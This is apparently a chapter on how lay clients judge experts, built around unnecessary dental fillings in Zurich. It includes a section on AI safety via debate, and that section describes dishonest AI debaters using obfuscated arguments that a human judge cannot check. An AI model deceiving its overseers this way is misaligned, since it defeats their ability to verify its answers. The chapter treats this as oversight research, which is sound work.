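In support of the second premise, Levy observes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. The campaign's supporters can accept that most scientists disagree with them and blame groupthink. They can also say that climate scientists have interests of their own because they depend on grants.

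The third and fourth premises are easiest to accept for independence. Scientists constantly rely on results they haven't checked, and the right amount of reliance varies from field to field. An outsider who learns that scientists defer to one another therefore can't tell whether they do it too much. Levy also doubts that novices can judge track records in disputes like the one over COVID-19 lockdowns, which depended partly on how much harm an economic slowdown would do. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but others have found that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. If experts can't agree on what happened in the last recession, a novice can hardly judge which of them predicts such effects well.

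The fifth premise is about what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which an expert passes judgement in a field where she lacks competence. A physicist who overrules virologists about a virus is probably wrong, despite her scientific training. Levy sees no reason to expect someone without that training to do better.

Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the people to whom it gives degrees, and someone who trusts an unreliable news channel will trust the guests it presents as experts. Both may reason equally carefully. He would therefore give up the search for criteria that could settle disputes between them and try to make the signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. As societies grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, people developed trade associations, stock exchanges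 and other ways to guarantee quality. Levy thinks we urgently need something similar for information, though he warns that governments and companies could abuse the power this would give them.

The best reply to Levy starts from track records. Someone who sees a forecast eclipse arrive on time has a reason to trust astronomers that doesn't rest on earlier trust in a university. If those astronomers train or recommend others, he has reason to trust them too. Levy is right that people on both sides of a dispute extend their trust in this way, but some of them may have started from successes that anyone could check.

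Levy replies that if such a track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would not persist. This may be true of public disputes, but each patient begins with little evidence about his own dentist. Nobody has set up a rival academy to defend the dentist's reading of an X-ray, either. The second premise is much less plausible for dentistry than for climate change.

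The fourth premise also requires more than a client always needs. A patient can learn something from two dentists' agreement without knowing exactly how far they depend on each other. In the calculation above, agreement from even a partly dependent dentist raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.86.

These replies work better for a forecast or a repair than for a filling because, as in Levy's example of the brake pads, the outcome doesn't show whether the work was necessary. A patient may still do better by seeing a second, independent dentist, but he can't conclude from the first dentist's successful fillings that he needs another filling. Levy's alternative is to trust well, but the patient can't learn from this how to do it, and Levy admits that the advice may not be very useful.

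### Whether authority depends on public trust

So far this section has assumed that an adviser's reliability does not depend on what her clients think of her. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) argue that the public's trust is part of what makes someone an expert authority. They define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field. They even say that, on matters that affect the public, nobody can be an expert without being trusted as one.

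Their main example is from September 2021, when a committee that advises the UK government declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Giubilini and colleagues doubt that Goldman's criteria would have helped a parent much, since experts on both sides could have similar credentials and track records, and many colleagues who agreed with them. They also argue that people can't identify experts by first finding out who knows the truth, because they consult experts when they don't know it themselves. People trust someone as an expert first, and that gives them a reason to believe what she says. Experts should therefore earn trust by being open about uncertainty, disagreement and the values behind their recommendations.

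Watson (2025) replies in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that this view, taken literally, makes it impossible for the public to distrust an expert, because anyone it distrusted would not be an expert. He therefore reads the view more charitably, as saying that an expert has authority when the public sees reasons to trust her. He rejects this version too, because Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her.

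Watson argues that a consensus which experts reach through years of training, experiment and mutual criticism is much more than a majority vote, and that public approval adds nothing to the reasons for believing it. Even if a reader finds that the doctors who blamed disease on bad air wrote more humbly and openly than the defenders of germ theory, he should still believe in germs. Watson also mentions the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that Shell planned to sink in 1995. Environmental groups objected and Shell broke it up on land instead, but a later analysis accepted by all parties found that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

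He also doubts that openness reliably produces trust. When hacked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many people mistook normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. Giubilini and colleagues could fairly answer that the release of stolen emails is not the kind of openness they recommend.

The two sides partly mean different things by authority. Parents' trust matters a great deal to a health agency that wants them to follow its advice. But a patient already knows whether he trusts his dentist, and wants to know whether he should. Watson's sense of the word is more useful to him, because his trust doesn't affect how decayed his tooth is.

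Watson agrees that credentials, track records and similar signs can't reliably separate experts from charlatans, especially when the stakes are high. He recommends forming a relationship with a trustworthy expert in a related field. A patient might ask a doctor he has known for years which dentist she uses. Watson says a patient who knows nobody suitable may have to suspend judgement. That is easier if treatment can wait, as with a shallow cavity, than if he has a toothache.

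### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

A patient with good reason to trust his dentist could add her opinion to his own reasons or let it replace them. Philosophers call the second option preemption. According to Watson's summary, Linda Zagzebski holds that once you recognise someone as an expert, you have a responsibility to defer to their judgement on matters in their field.

Suppose a dentist is right about 80% of teeth and her patient, judging alone, would be right about 55%. If he always follows her, he will be right 80% of the time, but if he overrules her in a random half of their disagreements, he will be right only 67.5% of the time. Overruling her would help only when she was especially likely to be wrong, and he may not be able to tell when that is.

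Suppose a doctor whose advice has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. If her judgement replaces all his reasons, he seems to have none left for refusing. *Preemptive Authority*, which defends the preemption view, accepts that he cannot reject her advice merely because it is outrageous. Expert judgements that seem outrageous are sometimes true, as with the claim that the earth moves, which must once have seemed outrageous to many people. But he may have evidence that she should not be trusted on this occasion, such as disagreement from other doctors. He can then reject the advice without relying on his own medical opinion.

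Keren argues in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) that recognising an authority is a different task from recognising an expert. Expertise covers a whole field, whereas authority on a particular question also depends on whether the expert's belief about that question is well founded. A dentist who has accidentally looked at the wrong patient's X-ray is still an expert in dentistry, but she has no authority on the tooth of the patient she is treating. That patient could check her degree, her interests and her record without discovering the mistake.

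Keren also sees a tension in deferring to an authority. The patient has to weigh evidence to decide whether to defer to the dentist, but if he does, he is supposed to stop weighing the reasons for and against her advice. One way to reduce the tension is to separate evidence about whether to trust her from evidence about the dental question itself. The name on the X-ray is a reason to doubt that she has looked at the right tooth. His own impression that the dark patch looks small is an opinion about dentistry, and he can reasonably ignore it.

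### First impressions of financial advisers

Even if the right signs exist, clients may use the wrong ones or give them too much weight. In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) tested how people judge financial advisers. Participants received advice from two advisers on a series of topics and had a financial incentive to choose well. In one version, one adviser gave bad advice on the first two topics and good advice on the last two, while the other did the reverse.

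People followed advisers more often when their good advice came before their bad advice. Two advisers who are each right about two topics out of four have equally good records, so a client who prefers the one who was right first is judging by the order of the advice.

The researchers also showed that an adviser could manipulate clients' opinions of her by choosing which topics came first and how difficult they were. She can begin with an easy question whose answer the client already knows, agree with him, and save the bad advice for a harder one. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are We Able to Judge Financial Advisers?* describes a similar approach, in which the adviser first confirms the client's own views on investing. The client is in effect judging her by a track record that covers only questions he could have answered himself. A dentist who tells a patient to brush twice a day and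 eat less sugar is right, but this shows almost nothing about whether she can judge a shallow cavity.

Once a client has a favourite adviser, he may interpret later advice in her favour. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, combined a model of learning with new experimental data and concluded that first impressions and confirmation bias have a widespread and significant economic impact in the market for financial advice. If a client treats unclear advice as good because he likes the adviser, each unclear answer increases his trust in her, although he has learned nothing about her competence.

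Participants in the original experiment benefited from their own past experience and used professional credentials to guide their choices. Bateman cautions, in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice*, that the experiment shows such manipulation is possible, not that advisers practise it. The Center for Retirement Research reports that about 7% of US financial advisers have misconduct records in civil or regulatory proceedings. A client who looks up an adviser's record can avoid some of these advisers, but one with a clean record may have committed misconduct that went undetected.

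Susan Thorp, another of the researchers, concluded that advisers needed higher qualifications and that regulators should enforce consumer protection laws more rigorously, according to the University of Sydney (2016). Clients can also protect themselves a little by considering whether an adviser's early good advice covered only things they already knew, because such advice shows only that the adviser knew them too.

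## Hearing experts who disagree

Suppose the patient in Zurich sees two dentists. One recommends a filling, and the other tells him to come back in a year. He couldn't judge either explanation by itself, but he can compare them, and each dentist may mention something the other left out.

Disagreement between two dentists does little by itself to help the patient. A Zurich dentist chosen at random would have given him bad advice 28% of the time. If he had seen two, both would have advised him badly about 8% of the time, and they would have disagreed about 40% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose between them would have led him to the wrong dentist in half of those disagreements, or 20% of the time, so he would still have followed bad advice 28% of the time. A second visit improves his chances only if he can pick the better dentist more often than a coin would. If he picked correctly in 70%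 of disagreements, he would follow bad advice about 20% of the time.

### Answering every objection

Goldman thinks that a novice can sometimes pick the better expert from the way the two argue. Suppose that whenever one expert offers evidence, her rival presents what looks like a rebuttal, but that she never manages to rebut anything he says. Goldman says that the rival has shown dialectical superiority. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are true, so he is still not assessing the advice directly. He makes two inferences about the experts instead:

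1. The best explanation of why one expert answers every objection and the other answers none is that he knows more about the question, or reasons better from what he knows.
2. The expert who knows more is more likely to be right.

The first inference fails if something other than knowledge explains the performance. Goldman says that an expert who replies quickly and smoothly may have already thought about the objections, but he considers this much weaker evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can sound the same. He cites Scott Brewer, who argued in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they did when the sophists taught rhetoric for money in ancient Greece and still do in adversarial legal systems. If a law firm chooses an expert witness for her confident manner, her confidence tells a juror little about her knowledge.

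Brewer's objection applies most clearly to manner, but a coach can also teach a witness to always give some reply. A client who only counts replies will then favour an expert who always has one over an expert who admits that she doesn't know. He can do a little better by asking whether a reply addresses the objection. If he asks a dentist how she knows that the decay will get deeper and she says that she has been in practice for twenty years, he can tell without any training that she hasn't answered his question.

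### A second opinion on the tooth

Suppose the first dentist says that the decay will get deeper. The second replies that decay in the enamel often stops, and shows the patient the guideline that recommends a check in a year. When he takes this back to the first dentist, she says only that she prefers to be on the safe side. The second dentist answers that a filling can itself raise the risk of later decay. The patient now has a reason to prefer the second dentist's advice, although he still can't see for himself that the decay is only in the enamel.

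The first dentist might have had a better reply, for example that this decay has already gone through the enamel, so the guideline doesn't apply. If the second dentist denies this, each has answered the other, and the patient can't use dialectical superiority to choose between them. But he now knows that they disagree about the depth of the decay, and he can put that question to a third dentist.

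In an ordinary second opinion, the patient hears each dentist separately, and neither has to answer the other's objections unless he passes them on. He can do this and still keep the second opinion independent if he waits until the second dentist has made her recommendation before telling each dentist what the other said.

### Cross-examination

In court, lawyers challenge the experts. Suppose the patient sues over an unnecessary filling, and an expert witness for the dentist testifies that any competent dentist would have drilled. The patient's lawyer then shows the witness a textbook chapter she once wrote, which recommends waiting in such cases. Jurors can see that she has contradicted herself even if they can't read an X-ray.

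If she explains that the chapter was about children's teeth, the juror may not know whether that matters, and the lawyer may not either, unless another dentist has prepared him. Cross-examination therefore helps lay people most when someone with training has found the weak point beforehand and the lawyer can reduce it to something they can check. This need for preparation also strengthens Brewer's objection, because both sides can pay for coaching and neither has to want the truth to come out.

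### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest as a way of training AI systems whose answers people cannot check. The simplest version has five rules:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true thing.
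5. One system's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win as often as possible.

The judge knows less than the debaters. Unlike lawyers, the debaters may choose which answer to defend, so neither has to argue for something false. If training works, they learn to give answers that would survive a debate, and a user can then ask them a question without staging a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make a false statement fit everything around it, whereas an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that the judge could not see. The honest player says a spot is a cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, has to call the spot a blade of grass. The honest player then points out that grass would continue above and below it, and the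 liar has to invent something else. Once their disagreement narrows to a single pixel, the honest player can reveal it to the judge.

Counting primes shows how such a debate can stay short. There are 25 prime numbers below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 above. The second figure is one too high, so Bob challenges it. Alice has to divide that half again, and at least one of her new figures must also be too high. After a few more rounds she may be claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and knows that Alice's original total was wrong. He has done some addition and one division, without counting the primes himself. With a million numbers, about twenty halvings would be enough.

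In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, one successful refutation is enough to win, because a debater who tells the truth should be able to defend each thing she says. The judge of a human debate might instead ask who made more good points. Irving and colleagues recognise that their rule does not suit an argument that adds up many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

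In theory, debate can greatly widen the range of questions a judge can settle. A judge who can only check finished answers can handle questions in NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which includes everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes the judge follows every small step correctly. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that a debate about advanced mathematics might end in a step whose terms the judge has never seen.

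### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could tell which half of the range contained the mistake. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in later experiments that debaters on the wrong side could produce long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not briefly rebut. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know that an argument is wrong without either being able to locate the mistake.

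Suppose someone multiplies two enormous primes and asks whether the result is prime. A quick test tells both Alice and Bob that it isn't, but neither can find the factors. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of her ten statements is false. Under the original rules Bob has to choose which one to challenge, and he will choose wrongly nine times out of ten.

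*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and they continue with that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge. She gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong.

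Bob can now say that Alice's main claim is false and that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. To keep the example to one round, suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range has no factor and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she gains nothing (9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0). Her false opening claim also earns her nothing, because the rules reward it only to the extent that Bob's own estimate agrees with it.

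Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find estimates good enough to keep her from gaining much on average. The computation this takes grows very quickly with the number of smaller claims at each step, so Alice may offer only a few at a time.

The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. If the number is prime, a dishonest Bob can still give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor and conclude that there is probably a factor somewhere. None of his ten estimates is far off, so Alice has no large error to point to. The protocol therefore guarantees Alice success only when her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

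Alice's argument has a ρ of 10. If one of her ten statements is false, and it could equally be any of them, each has a 0.1 chance of being false but the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 1/0.1. A longer chain of statements has a higher ρ. An argument from a majority of studies is sturdier. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. Two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives each a 0.25 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. It stays at 4 with 1,200 studies if the proportion is the same.

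The protocol will reject some correct arguments because they are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish these arguments from fragile ones that are false. Their original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. The theorem is about idealised players, so it doesn't show how well a human judge would do. A patient whose dentist gives a long argument for drilling can still borrow the idea by asking another dentist how likely each step is, which may be easier for the second dentist than finding the step that is wrong.

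### Debates about a hidden text

Researchers have usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. To make the comparison fair, they have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer. Earlier experiments with one or two rounds of debate had found no benefit. Michael and colleagues thought their result differed because the judge could not read the story at all, could ask questions and could decide when to stop.

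Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judge, but used AI debaters. With the most persuasive ones, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without help. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones. The consultant result suggests that a client with only one adviser is worse off with a more eloquent one when he doesn't know which side she is on.

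In both experiments the judges didn't have the text, but an ordinary reader can understand a sentence that settles the question if a debater quotes it. The patient has his X-ray but lacks the training to read it, so he can't tell how deep the decay is however long he looks.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without a hidden text, using weaker AI systems as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate without a hidden text did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone, and could do harm if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

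### Judges who already have an opinion

Patients often arrive with beliefs about their problem, and two later studies tested judges who also had prior beliefs about the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The AI debaters and consultants could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

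People with mainstream views were about 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Sceptics improved after both procedures, so debate is not the only way to correct them.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, and did not give the debaters a hidden text. They collected 507 human judgements. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By design, about half the participants held the wrong general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

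| Procedure | Judgements | Right before | Right after | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% | No |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, followed by a different but related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

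The debate group started almost ten points below the consultancy group, and below the level of guessing, so it had more room to improve. Their final scores differed by only nine points, which chance could produce in groups of this size. Participants in two other conditions also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other, compared with 16 in the debate group, and neither of these smaller gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

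The best evidence for debate in this study comes from which people changed their minds. Of the 38 people who were right before the debate, only 4 switched to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the right one. After consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they had been right (18 of 41) or wrong (16 of 39), yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than after debate.

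Carro and colleagues interpret the third row of the table as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the rise was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish this. The voting results are also indirect, because nobody actually voted and the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. Discussing a debate with one another did not make participants more accurate than reading it had. Even after a debate, only 44% of those with the wrong general belief chose the right statement.

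### One adviser and no opponent

Most clients are in the position of the judge in a consultancy. They hear one adviser defend one answer and may ask questions, but nobody present has a reason to point out the adviser's mistakes.

Real advisers, however, don't toss a coin to decide what to recommend. In the figures from Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for a falsehood. If clients reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would end up right about 79% of the time, which is better than the 70% after debate. Debate would do better only if the adviser was right less than about 70% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since people may respond differently to an adviser they have reason to trust. But it suggests that debate mainly protects clients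 from bad advisers, and that clients with good ones may not need it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic adviser. They told 192 people that an AI system was usually but not always right, and gave each of them four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The system answered three of the four correctly. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

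Half the participants first read the system's arguments for both possible answers, a kind of debate without replies. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy. They were generally less inclined to adopt the system's answer, and did better on the questions it had got wrong. But the probabilities they stated were less accurate overall than those of the other participants. Reading both sides seems to have made them more sceptical of the system, but not much better at telling when it was wrong.

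Some participants did catch the system's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which a person was right although the system's original answer was wrong. In 40, the person got the system to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer by asking in several ways, or did both. In another 20, the system gave the right answer this time. In a second study, participants checked an AI system's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

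### AI systems as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tested AI systems as judges of debates, with mixed results. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiment, debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%. Rahman and colleagues found that after a debate, ordinary AI judges did about as well as people (69.8%), and AI judges imitating particular people did better (78.5%).

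Carro and colleagues had less success with debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from debate than judges who had not seen the text.

Panels of AI judges were no more reliable. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge who was outvoted tended to give in. Judges who started with the correct general belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those who started with the wrong belief adopted the right answer 18% of the time. The pattern was reversed when the panel used different models. People who want several AI judges should therefore not use copies of one model, for much the same reason that a patient learns little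 from consulting dentists who defer to the first one.

### Getting a debate

A patient who wants more than a consultancy has to arrange several things that researchers provide for their judges.

| What judges get in an experiment | What the patient would have to arrange |
|---|---|
| An expert for each answer | A second dentist, who may simply agree with the first |
| Debaters with the same information | A copy of the X-ray and of his earlier records |
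| Replies to each objection | Written reasons that he can pass from one dentist to the other |
| Debaters who want to expose each other's mistakes | A second dentist who will not do the filling herself and doesn't mind contradicting a colleague |
| A guarantee that one of the two answers is right | Nothing he can do, since both dentists may have missed a better treatment |

The motive to find mistakes is probably the most difficult of these. A dentist who would earn the fee for the filling gains nothing by arguing against it, and one who knows the first dentist may prefer to be polite. An AI system might criticise both dentists, but the patient would then have to decide how far to trust it.

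If the dentists still disagree after answering each other, he can consider which mistake would be easier to put right. He could decide to have a filling only if both recommend it. In Zurich this would have made an unnecessary filling much less likely. But some people who need a filling would have to wait. If each dentist independently spots 80% of the teeth that need one, both will recommend it for only 64% of them, so 36% of those teeth would go unfilled for now instead of 20%. That may be acceptable for a shallow cavity that a dentist will look at again in a year, but hardly for a tooth that already hurts.

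## Oversight by people who can judge

A patient whose two dentists still disagree needs help from somebody who can read the X-ray and has no stake in the answer. He can't rely on the market for this help. Diners put a bad restaurant out of business by not going back, but a patient who has had an unnecessary filling may keep seeing the same dentist for years.

### Why experience does not teach the client

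Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before he pays, and wine as an example of an experience good, which he can judge once he has drunk it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third class, credence goods. The buyer of a credence good doesn't know whether he needed what he bought, and sometimes he can't tell what he got.

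The success of a filling, like that of the new brake pads in Levy's example, does not show that the work was necessary. Bad results can mislead a client too, as Emons shows in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. A wisdom tooth can start to hurt even if it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a patient with toothache can't conclude that his dentist missed something. Having had many fillings therefore hardly helps a patient judge the next one.

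### Three ways to cheat

When a seller knows more than the client, he can cheat the client in three ways. A mechanic who replaces parts that still work is overtreating, because the extra work costs more than it is worth to the car's owner. If he does too little and the car still won't start, he is undertreating. If he does the right repair but also bills for a filter he never changed, he is overcharging.

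Dulleck and colleagues' model shows how much a seller can gain from each. Suppose a patient's cavity is equally likely to be deep or shallow, and only the dentist can tell which. A filling costs her 6 to provide and cures either kind. Fluoride varnish costs her 2 and cures only a shallow cavity. She charges 8 for a filling and 4 for varnish, and a cure is worth 10 to the patient.

| The tooth needs | She provides | She charges | She earns | The patient gains | What it is | What would prevent it |
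|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | Filling | 8 | 2 | 2 | Honest | – |
| Varnish | Varnish | 4 | 2 | 6 | Honest | – |
| Varnish | Varnish | 8 | 6 | 2 | Overcharging | Verifiability |
| Varnish | Filling | 8 | 2 | 2 | Overtreatment | Neither rule |
| Filling | Varnish | 4 | 2 | −4 | Undertreatment | Liability |
| Filling | Varnish | 8 | 6 | −8 | Undertreatment, billed as a filling | Either rule |

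An honest dentist earns 2 whichever treatment the tooth needs. If she applies varnish and charges for a filling, she earns 6. A patient who needed the filling has then paid 8 for nothing.

The last column refers to two rules. Under liability, the dentist must provide a treatment that is good enough to cure the patient. Under verifiability, the patient can see which treatment he received, so the dentist can't bill him for a different one, but he can't tell whether he needed the treatment.

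If neither rule applies, a dentist who cares only about money will always apply varnish and charge 8. A patient who expects this has an even chance of being cured. That chance is worth 5 to him on average, so he would lose 3 by going and should stay at home. With liability, the dentist still charges 8 every time, but the patient is always cured and gains 2.

With verifiability alone, the result depends on her prices. If she charges 8 for a filling and 4 for varnish, she earns the same from both and has no reason to cheat. If she charged 6 for varnish, she would earn 4 from it and only 2 from a filling, and would be tempted to undertreat. If she charged 3, she would earn only 1 from varnish and would be tempted to drill when varnish would do. In theory, sellers should choose prices that remove the temptation, because clients can see the price list and will pay more to a seller they can trust.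 By this reasoning, either rule should be enough to make the market work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), a survey of the theory, is the source of the argument.

### Sellers and clients in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 students, who played for real money in groups of four sellers and four clients. In each of 16 rounds the sellers set their own prices, and the clients decided whether to buy. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6. The researchers ran 16 conditions, one for every combination of four features: liability, verifiability, reputation (clients could recognise sellers they had met before) and competition (clients could choose among the four sellers).

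These are the results without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, not counting what they could have earned by staying out.

| Rule | Clients who bought | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
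| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability made a great difference, but verifiability made almost none. Without liability, clients earned about 1 per round, less than if they had never bought. Even when neither rule applied, 27% of sellers gave every client the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

Verifiability failed partly because of the prices. When it was the only rule, about 95% of the price lists made undertreatment the more profitable choice. But even at prices of 8 and 4, which made both treatments equally profitable, sellers still overtreated 38% of the clients who needed the cheap treatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than their clients. A seller who provides the cheap treatment earns 2 while the client gains 6, but if she overtreats him, they get 2 each. Few sellers chose these prices, so the 38% is a rough figure, but it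 is still a reason to doubt that a regulator could keep dentists honest just by making every treatment equally profitable.

Reputation also did little. When neither rule applied, it raised the share of clients who bought from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment was no less common. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that clients became too trusting. Earlier experiments found much larger effects of reputation with experience goods, where a client always discovers that a seller has cheated him. Here, even a seller who gave everyone the cheap treatment cured clients with minor problems, so they had no reason to avoid her next time. Clients also knew only how a seller had treated them, so a public record of how she had treated others might have worked better.

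Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more clients into the market. But when neither rule applied, efficiency was 13% with competition and 18% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Competition clearly raised efficiency, from 16% to 34%, only when verifiability was the sole rule. Sellers compete on price because clients can compare prices before they buy, but clients can't compare how honestly sellers diagnose.

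Overtreatment was rare in the basic conditions, at 6% or less, but it was the problem in Zurich. One reason may be that a seller who can overcharge has no need to overtreat, since she can bill for a filling without providing one. A dentist can't easily do this, because the patient knows whether she has drilled his tooth, so she has to give him a filling to collect the fee for one. Dulleck and colleagues also point out that insurance makes medical patients less worried about unnecessary treatment, but this can't explain much in Zurich, where patients pay for nearly all their dental care themselves.

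### Holding an adviser liable

The experiment shows what perfect liability would achieve, because its software gave sellers no option to undertreat anyone. Outside a laboratory, somebody has to discover and prove that a treatment was inadequate.

According to Dulleck and colleagues, a court may be unable to measure whether a treatment worked, for example when the patient says he is still in pain. They add that the result may also depend on the patient, who may not have brushed his teeth. Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel (2020) note in *Monitoring institutions in health care markets* that most patients never consider going to court because they lack the expertise, and that many lawsuits against experts fail.

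Even if liability worked well, it might harm the patient in Zurich. A dentist who leaves his shallow cavity alone may worry that it will get deeper and he will sue. If she fills it, he will probably never find out that he didn't need the filling. Dulleck and colleagues likewise argue that doctors in general have a reason to do too much when diagnosis is uncertain and patients can sue over insufficient treatment.

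Angerer and colleagues adapted the experiment to test a more realistic form of liability. The sellers were "physicians", who could cheat in any of the three ways but paid a fine if a check exposed them. In some conditions, patients could pay for a check after seeing their outcome. In others, a third party checked each case with a probability of 65%, 35% or 10%.

Undertreatment and overcharging fell when patients could request a check, and also when the chance of a random check was at least 35%. A 10% chance made no clear difference. The dental example suggests why. A dentist who bills varnish as a filling earns 4 more than an honest one. If she has a 35% chance of being caught, a fine of 12 makes cheating unprofitable, but with a 10% chance the fine has to be more than 40.

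In Germany, a medical service reviews roughly 5–15% of hospital inpatient cases. Checks this infrequent can reduce dishonesty if the penalty is severe. In another experiment, by Angerer and colleagues, participants playing doctors could earn more by reporting that newborn babies weighed less than they did. They underreported the weight in almost three-quarters of cases when nobody checked, and in about half when there was a 10% chance of an audit. Anyone caught lost all their earnings except the fee for turning up. However, participants also became more dishonest in reports where the audit could not detect a lie.

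### Sending a client who needs nothing

An auditor who has only a dentist's records depends on what the dentist wrote down. The researchers in Zurich avoided this dependence by sending a patient whose needs they already knew. Neither patients nor the dentists' records would have revealed what their 28% figure measured.

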